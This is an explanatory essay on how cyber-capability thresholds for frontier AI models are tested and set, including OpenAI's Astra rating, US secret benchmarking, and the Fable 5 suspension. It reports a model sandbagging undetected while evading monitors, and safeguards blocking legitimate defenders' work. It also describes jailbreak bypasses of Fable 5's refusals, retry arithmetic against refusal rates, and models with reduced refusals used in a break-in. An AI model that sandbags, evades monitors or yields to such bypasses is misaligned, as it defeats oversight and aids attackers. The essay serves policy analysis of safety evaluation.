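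AISI's published results cover some of this step. Its range reports describe a kind of target, such as a small and weakly defended company network, and its four tiers of tasks use nearly the same categories of people as the template. But AISI does not list the attackers and targets for which a model's low score would rule out meaningful help. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 mostly compared the model with other models. These gaps exist partly because the institutes publish measurements and the template leaves the argument to developers. Governments may also keep fuller lists secret. Goemans and colleagues note that some attack methods are not public for national security reasons, and suggest that developers work with the authorities on this step.

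### Choosing tasks that stand in for the harm

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they choose "proxy tasks" that should predict whether it could. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks using only internet search. The developer then has to show that the model cannot raise a non-expert to the apprentices' level.

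A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly on. CAISI guarded against a similar problem by committing to its tests before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results.

Published comparisons with humans are harder to find. AISI has timed experts on some of its tasks, but it does not appear to have published how often unaided people in each tier solve them. RAND's trial included people working without AI, but it used different tasks from AISI's.

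The U.S. AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, said in its draft guidelines that a model's failure on such puzzles that take human experts a short time is some evidence that it would also fail at real vulnerability discovery that takes them much longer. This is a good form of argument because the model has failed at a task easier than the harmful one. The best closed-weight models now solve most of AISI's expert-level tasks, so their developers can no longer use this argument, but it can still be made for weaker models, including some open-weight ones.

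### Showing that the model fails under adequate elicitation

Under the template, evaluators should put in as much effort as the attacker in question could. A technical non-expert is assumed to have up to $1,000 and several weeks, and the best-resourced states between $10 million and $1 billion and several years. Under the most demanding standard, evaluators keep improving the prompts, the tools and the model's training until no known method would predictably bring a large gain. Independent reviewers then read the records of the attempts.

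AISI's and CAISI's tests fall short of that standard. Both use simple scaffolds, and AISI's token limits cut models off while their scores on narrow tasks are still rising, even though higher limits are known to improve scores. Such tests may be enough to argue that a model wouldn't meaningfully help a beginner with $1,000, but they are not enough to argue the same about a state agency.

The template also requires the developer to rule out sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms for strategic reasons. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models at the time could do this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do it without detection in tests that pushed it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI had largely instructed the model to behave this way, so the finding doesn't show that the model is inclined to sandbag. But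 a developer can no longer dismiss sandbagging by arguing that models aren't capable of it.

Goemans and colleagues' main remedy is fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of successful attempts. This should make it hard for a model to keep an ability hidden. But fine-tuning can fail if the examples are poor, and a state might have better examples than the evaluators do.

### Leaving a margin

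Even a careful test will miss something, so the template recommends setting the pass mark below the level at which harm would begin. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft calls this buffer a "margin of safety". It recommends a larger margin when the risk is more severe or less certain, and points out that attackers will keep learning how to use a model after its release. Neither document specifies how large the margin should be.

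The allowances can add up quickly. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours. If evaluators think their tests understate the length of task it can handle by a factor of two, and that better scaffolds will double that length again after release, they should clear the model only if it fails at tasks longer than two hours in testing. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February 2026, new models would go from two-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in a little over nine months.

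Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a margin for any named model, and this is the clearest omission from their reports. AISI often warns that its scores understate what models can do, which implies that a margin is necessary, but it has not estimated how large the margin should be. AISI's surprise at the Zero Energy results suggests that specialists can also badly misjudge how long a margin will last.

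### What zero successes can show

Suppose that a model has a fixed chance p of succeeding in each attempt and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a run of failures that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with the result |
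|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 41 | 7% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a model fails all ten of its attempts on a cyber range, evaluators still can't rule out with 95% confidence that it would succeed a quarter of the time. When a model has failed more than a few attempts without a success, the highest success rate they can't rule out is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

If a model's true success rate is at the formula's upper limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluator did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A run of failures therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only models that would give that attacker an even better chance. To offer any reassurance about an attacker who will try 300 times, an evaluator needs a run of far more than 300 failures.

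According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, how much retries matter depends on the attack. An attacker can debug an exploit on a private copy of the software as often as necessary, but may get only one chance against a closely monitored network. Price also affects how many times an attacker can try. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its ranges cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the template's non-expert could buy about 840 attempts with $1,000. With a success rate of 0.36% per attempt, that person would have a 95% chance of completing the attack at least once. An evaluator could make the same 840 attempts for the same price, plus staff time, but AISI usually makes ten.

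The limits in the table also apply only to attempts like those tested. If the 41 flaws in the test are a fair sample, Kimi K3's limit of 7% applies to recent flaws in one browser engine. It does not apply to office software or login systems, where the true rate could be higher or lower.

Repeating the same few tasks does not solve this problem. AISI's comparison subset has eight expert-level tasks, and a model usually makes five attempts at each. If a model failed all forty attempts, the upper limit on its success rate on those eight tasks would be about 7%. But the evaluator would have sampled only eight expert tasks, so the upper limit on the share of all expert tasks the model could solve would be about 31%. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures on Zero Energy have the same weakness, since they all took place on one network.

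Zero successes on a task are more convincing evidence that a model falls below a threshold when the evaluator also reports how the model failed. A model that gets stuck at the first step every time, even with several scaffolds and plenty of tokens left, is probably much further from success than one that stops just before the end. Failure on easier versions of the task would strengthen the case further.

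### Comparison with existing tools

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary draft guidelines, AI 800-1, recommend measuring a model's risk against the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. NIST says the second draft, from January 2025, drew on comments from more than 70 experts.

For cyberattacks, the draft suggests starting with the harm that a category of attack causes now and estimating how the model would change it. A model might let each attacker make more attempts (automation) or succeed more often (attainment), or let more people carry out attacks (accessibility). For example, if a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an operation requires, each operation takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If harm rises in proportion, the model increases it by 25%.

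The three effects multiply. If a model also raised the success rate by a fifth and the number of attackers by a tenth, successful attacks would rise by 65% (1.25 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.65), perhaps without moving anyone into a higher tier of skill. The template's test could miss that increase entirely. According to the draft, real effects are unlikely to be so regular, because extra targets may be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks may attract more criminals.

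When the baseline includes existing models, evaluators can miss a large increase in risk that builds up over several models. If ten successive models each increase successful attacks by 10% over the one before, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet by the end there are 2.6 times as many successful attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this by considering whether a harm would be possible without frontier AI, and gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline. A fixed baseline like this is better for judging how much danger has built up, but it doesn't show whether withholding one model would achieve anything when people can already download a similar one. Comparing the model with existing ones is better for that decision.

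The comparison also depends on how a developer releases a model. Abbate and Lekas commented on the first draft for the Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group. They wanted the guidelines to distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones, because they feared that treating all models alike would produce recommendations that did not suit some of them.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

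OpenAI's framework states its thresholds in words. Meeting either condition is enough to reach a level.

| Level | First condition | Second condition | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Strong safeguards before release |
| Critical | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention | Devises and carries out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified them |

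The framework covers only very severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model below the High threshold could therefore still help ordinary criminals.

Thresholds stated in words do not become obsolete when models approach the maximum score on a benchmark. Goemans and colleagues also prefer a verbal threshold for overall risk, because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. But careful evaluators can disagree, even with the same results, about whether a target was "reasonably hardened" or how many systems count as "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold vague and says the Critical threshold sounds extremely high. It also objects that a model might greatly help human attackers before it can automate their work. This is a serious gap,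 because a threshold based on automation may miss the uplift that a study of people using the model would measure.

### "Ruled out", "not ruled out" and "reached"

An evaluator who compares a model with a threshold can reach one of three findings, and a rule can specify a response to any of them.

| Finding | What the evidence shows | Who has to prove what, if restrictions depend on it |
|---|---|---|
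| Ruled out | The model is below the threshold | The developer must prove inability to avoid restrictions |
| Not ruled out | The model may be above or below it | Doubt is enough to restrict, so the developer must remove it |
| Reached | The model is at or above the threshold | Whoever wants restrictions must prove the capability |

The first two rows describe the same rule from opposite sides. A poor test leads to more restrictions if a developer restricts every model it can't show is below the threshold, but to fewer if it restricts only models shown to have reached it. Under the second policy, the developer has little reason to test thoroughly.

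Suppose a threshold is a 10% success rate on a range and an evaluator makes ten attempts. Ten failures wouldn't be enough to rule out a 10% rate, because doing so at 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row. Showing that the model has reached 10% would take at least four successes in the ten attempts. Any result from zero to three leaves the question open, including Kimi K3's one success in ten and Mythos Preview's three on The Last Ones. With tests this small, the outcome would often depend on the evaluator's rule for handling inconclusive results.

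OpenAI has moved towards taking precautions when it is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. In its April 2025 framework, the company said it had until then been confident that its models were safe to deploy because of their limitations, which is an inability argument. GPT-5 solved 27% of a set of capture-the-flag tasks that August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. By December, OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach its High threshold, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

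OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise says that the company is "treating" its three GPT-5.6 models as High. This cautious approach spares the company a long argument about whether each model qualifies, but the wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI believes that a model has clearly reached the level or only that it might have.

### The Astra decision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security controls, began monitoring all agentic use of the model for risky actions, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

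Read literally, the framework's halt applies to a model that has reached Critical. OpenAI paused only some of the work, and did so on the weaker finding that Critical was "not ruled out". This seems reasonable, because waiting for proof would have left a possibly Critical model under controls designed for a less capable one.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold. It described expert-led assessments as well as the tests on browser flaws. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released the model two days later and confirmed the rating.

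The evidence is strong for the systems OpenAI described, but the framework's first condition requires "many" hardened systems. In its public account, OpenAI names only a few kinds of target and doesn't say how much the experts steered the model. OpenAI's summary of the threshold also describes a model working without a person "guiding each step", which is a little easier to satisfy than the framework's "without human intervention".

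Irregular, an outside evaluator, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The browser test ran with the protective sandbox turned off, so the exploit would not have been a complete attack on a normal browser.

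Irregular's result would have been a weak basis for ruling out Critical, since OpenAI's experts had already seen Astra break through a hardened browser. The result does show that the rating depends heavily on what counts as "hardened". The Zero Energy results later provided evidence on the framework's second condition, since the Astra models had only a broad goal and found original ways to reach it. In December, AISI said the results supported the Critical rating, but the target may not have been hardened enough, given the missing defenders and the configuration error.

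AISI published that support almost three months after Astra's release. If OpenAI had waited for an outside body to confirm the Critical rating before acting on it, it would have released Astra without the protections the rating called for.

OpenAI still released the model after it reached Critical, because its framework allows this once the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. The argument for safety now depended on safeguards rather than the model's lack of capability, and safeguards need their own evidence. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's filters, monitoring and account bans should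 make the real chance lower.

### Where to set the line

People who want a low threshold mainly argue that some mistakes can't be undone, above all releasing a dangerous model's weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges in its draft that no evaluation with a deadline can reproduce what thousands of people will try after a release. A threshold set where harm begins would therefore be too high, because the model might cross it later even if its developer changes nothing.

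OpenAI attributed the July break-in at Hugging Face to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, all running with reduced refusals. OpenAI rated Sol High, which is below its top level, Critical. The incident shows that a model can contribute to a serious attack without reaching the top level. It doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, since the stronger model may have done the hardest parts and one break-in falls short of the "many" hardened systems in the definition of Critical. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol solved only 19 of 197 challenges on real systems but still found and exploited serious unknown flaws in several of them. Looking only at its failure rate of about 90% would miss those successes.

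Those who want a higher threshold point out that security professionals also find vulnerabilities, write exploits and probe networks, so a low threshold would flag a model for being good at legitimate work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft acknowledges that developers may be unable to block all harmful requests without also blocking some legitimate ones, because the two can look the same. Attackers can also use existing tools or an open-weight model instead.

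Safeguards can also hinder a victim responding to an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack against it, American frontier models' safeguards interfered, so it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

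Much of this dispute is about the cost of each kind of mistake, which no hacking test measures. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of restricting a harmless model, and M the cost of clearing a dangerous one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when:

p > F / (F + M)

If wrongly clearing a model would be three times as harmful as wrongly restricting it, the developer should restrict it when p, the probability that it exceeds the capability threshold, is above 25%. If wrongly clearing it would be 20 times as harmful, the figure falls to about 5%. Two people who agree on the test results and on p can therefore want different decisions if they disagree about how harmful each error would be.

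The formula supports a lower threshold for open-weight models, because M is larger when nobody can withdraw the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that cyber misuse of closed-weight models is relatively low-stakes when the developer can withdraw the model, since people will probably notice small-scale misuse before it grows. This argument depends on good monitoring, and the fastest attacks may leave little time to react.

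Developers of closed-weight models can also reduce F by giving only vetted defenders access to certain abilities. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft recommends considering such staged releases for models with strong hacking skills, so that defenders can find and fix flaws first. It cautions that organisations are slow to install fixes and that many old systems no longer receive them. A head start of a few weeks might therefore protect a large software company but do little for a hospital running old equipment.

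An open-weight developer can delay the release and share the model with defenders in the meantime, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. After the release, it can't give defenders more access than attackers have. With a low threshold for withholding the weights, defenders who need to run the model on their own computers can't get it, while with a high threshold, attackers can get it and keep it permanently.

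## Who sets the threshold, and whether it can be public

Hacking tests cannot measure how serious a mistake it would be to clear a dangerous model or restrict a harmless one, so someone needs the authority to set the threshold. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, now decides which models have crossed a secret threshold. Britain publishes test results but apparently no threshold, and the European Union asks developers to define their own.

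### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking ability. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director must consult other officials before designating a model but doesn't need their agreement. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director both helps to set the standard and judges models against it.

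The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, expects the reviews to draw on CAISI's expertise, but the order doesn't require this. Readers of CAISI's published scores therefore can't tell whether the scores affect a designation.

The process is voluntary for developers. They can ask whether a model under development qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. They can also help choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

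An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days. Thirty days would have been enough for CAISI's three-week assessment of GLM-5.2, but not for a months-long study of people using AI, such as RAND's trial. The designation will therefore probably depend on what a model can do by itself, with uplift inferred from that. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss risks if the review is too short, the criteria are too narrow or major developers decline to take part.

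### What is known about the framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many observers had expected to see the framework's details.

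Some details of the framework have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reported on 4 August that it covers closed-weight models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release. Because a model can improve considerably between versions, testing a near-final one gives results more relevant to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix a problem.

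The framework leaves out open-weight models, even though nobody can undo their release. This may matter little for now, because the open-weight models that have caused the most concern about hacking are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them for review by American intelligence. It would matter more if an American company planned to release the weights of a leading model.

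Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is deciding, without legislation or outside oversight, which models companies can release. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

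The refusal letter, dated 30 October, covers 30 records totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of these records, which includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relied on a cybersecurity law and protections for internal deliberations and confidential business information. In August, a White House official had defended the secrecy differently, telling Axios that the government need not broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

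The list shows that officials are using the system. Twenty-eight of the records are messages to AI developers naming partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so the government was already choosing who got access five weeks before it finished the framework. The public list doesn't identify the models or show how they scored.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

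The government had already shown that it could stop a release without the framework. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using either model without an export licence. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order came ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 and seven weeks before the classified benchmark was due.

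Commerce acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the bypass unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

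If that is right, the reported results gave an attacker no uplift over models that people could already use. Anthropic made the right kind of comparison, and anyone with Amazon's report could check it. An outside security researcher who reviewed the findings thought the questions in them were ones that "normal defenders would ask", according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. But Anthropic was losing business, and its comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. It doesn't measure how much a skilled attacker could have done with the same bypass and more time, and neither side has published a test of that.

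#### What the government disclosed

The government doesn't appear to have published any test score, threshold or technical account supporting the order. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Bloomberg later published the letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models made possible. The article also casts doubt on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

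An administration official gave a fuller explanation in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 12 June. The official said that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. On this account, the decision depended on the state of the government's defences as well as on the model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive, fear that a group linked to China might gain access, but its sources for this are anonymous.

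Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applied to the old safeguards too, the government's own testers may not have shared the alarm that led to the order.

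According to Cyber Security News, a trade publication, Commerce based its decision on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and cooperate on future releases, and on a new evaluation of "diversion risk". These reasons concern safeguards, conduct and who might obtain the models, so they don't show how capable a model must be before the government will act.

Other developers could still conclude that they need the government's approval before a wide release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited the release to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now "voluntary" in name only. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Howard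 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

### Britain and the European Union

AISI publishes scores, many of its test settings and long accounts of what its tests leave out, but it doesn't appear to have published a result above which it would advise against releasing a model. When it supported the "Critical" rating of OpenAI's Astra models in December, it was applying OpenAI's threshold, not one of its own.

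AISI also has no power to block a release and depends on developers for early access. In 2024, the British government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it doesn't appear to have introduced a bill. A law could make pre-release testing compulsory, which would end AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill. To set a threshold, Parliament, ministers or a regulator would also have to decide how much capability is too much.

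American secrecy could affect Britain's published record too. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If American rules stopped companies from sharing models this way, AISI would have to test American models after release, as it often does with Chinese ones.

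The European Union has made more of its rules public. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American process with the published criteria in the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed that threshold. But the threshold measures only the computation used in training, so a small model that is very good at hacking could fall below it.

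The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with hacking more directly, listing cyber offence as a systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to define tiers of risk for their models, so each knows where its thresholds are because it wrote them. But two companies can set their thresholds at different levels, and each has a commercial reason to set them high.

### The case for secrecy

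Public test tasks soon lose their value, usually because models that saw them in training score too high. A danger threshold also gives developers a reason to want low scores, because they avoid restrictions if their model scores below it. A company that knew the exact tasks and the threshold could train its model to do badly on those tasks without making it any less useful to an attacker.

Foreign governments and criminals could also learn from the tasks. A realistic test might contain security flaws that nobody has fixed, or copy the layout of a sensitive network. Even a list of the skills being tested could show an adversary which kinds of attack worry the NSA most.

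These are strong reasons to hide the tasks but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret but publishes their number, their difficulty and how well models do on them. OpenAI publishes the wording of its thresholds. A government could likewise state in a sentence or two what a model must be able to do before it counts as dangerous. Attackers would learn little from a statement such as "can take over a well-defended company network without human help".

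Confidentiality also protects companies. The government says it compiled its lists of trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists, which is a plausible reason to withhold the 28 messages that name those partners. But that doesn't explain why the whole seven-page framework has to stay secret.

### The case against secrecy

Outsiders can't find errors in a test that is kept secret. AISI disclosed that a router error had given models extra access on Zero Energy, so readers could give the result less weight. A similar error in the NSA's benchmark could lead the government to restrict a harmless model or clear a dangerous one, and only people with security clearances could notice it.

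Developers also need to plan. A company can reduce some of the uncertainty by asking the government about a particular model, but by then it may have spent heavily on training. Firms that officials did not invite to the August meetings knew even less. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

Another concern is favouritism. The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model, or holding back one company's model while approving a rival's. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports speculation that the June order was connected to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein writes that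 the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

None of this proves a political motive. Amazon's report concerned an Anthropic model. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that another government might have done the same. Publishing the threshold would let people check whether officials had treated two similar models alike, though it would not prevent favouritism.

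Secrecy could also hide officials deferring too much to the industry. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) reports on a survey of 111 national security practitioners, in which respondents worried that the government's dependence on AI companies' expertise could let those companies shape the rules in their own interest. Three leading developers saw a draft of the framework, and the public can't tell what they asked officials to change.

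Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold can become outdated within months as other models gain the same ability. For example, a rule written in March 2026 that restricted any model able to complete The Last Ones would have applied only to Mythos Preview in April. By July it would have covered several released models and Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to publish. After that, restricting one more closed-weight model for the same ability would have denied attackers much less.

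Falling prices have the opposite effect and make an old threshold too lenient. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts would pass under a 5% limit. If each attempt costs $40, an attacker with $1,000 can try 25 times and has a 40% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $10, the same money buys 100 attempts and an 87% chance. The model still passes with the same score, but it has become much more useful to that attacker.

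Defences change as well, and once most organisations have fixed a type of flaw, a model that exploits it is less dangerous than its score suggests. The official who wanted Mythos 5 locked down only until the government had strengthened its systems was reasoning this way. Such a restriction needs an end date or a condition for lifting it, or it may stay in place after the weakness has been fixed.

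### What a relative threshold would do

A relative threshold moves with its point of comparison. One version compares a model with the best models available, as the American framework seems to do with the phrase "state-of-the-art". That version never becomes obsolete, but it measures a model's rank instead of how dangerous it is.

For example, suppose models become dangerous once they can do tasks that take an expert two hours, and a rule covers any model that can do tasks at least half as long as the best model can. When the best model can do one-hour tasks, the rule covers a harmless model that can do 40-minute tasks. When the best model can do eight-hour tasks, the threshold is four hours, so a dangerous model that can do three-hour tasks is not reviewed.

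Another version measures how much a model adds to the tools attackers already have, which is closer to uplift. Anthropic has proposed a similar measure for grading jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, including weaker AI models. It also scores how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easily someone could find it.

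Under that system, the bypass Amazon reported would score low for capability gain, because older models could produce the same results. But those older models were among the reasons for concern about AI and hacking, so a threshold based only on comparison with earlier models can miss danger that has already built up.

A government could combine a fixed threshold with a moving one by keeping the same description of the harm it wants to prevent and regularly revising the tests, budgets and scores that indicate it. The order leaves room for this, since it tells agencies to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it. But if the threshold is secret and the NSA clears a model that resembles one it designated a year earlier, outsiders won't know whether the new model did worse in testing, defences had improved, or the agency had raised the threshold.
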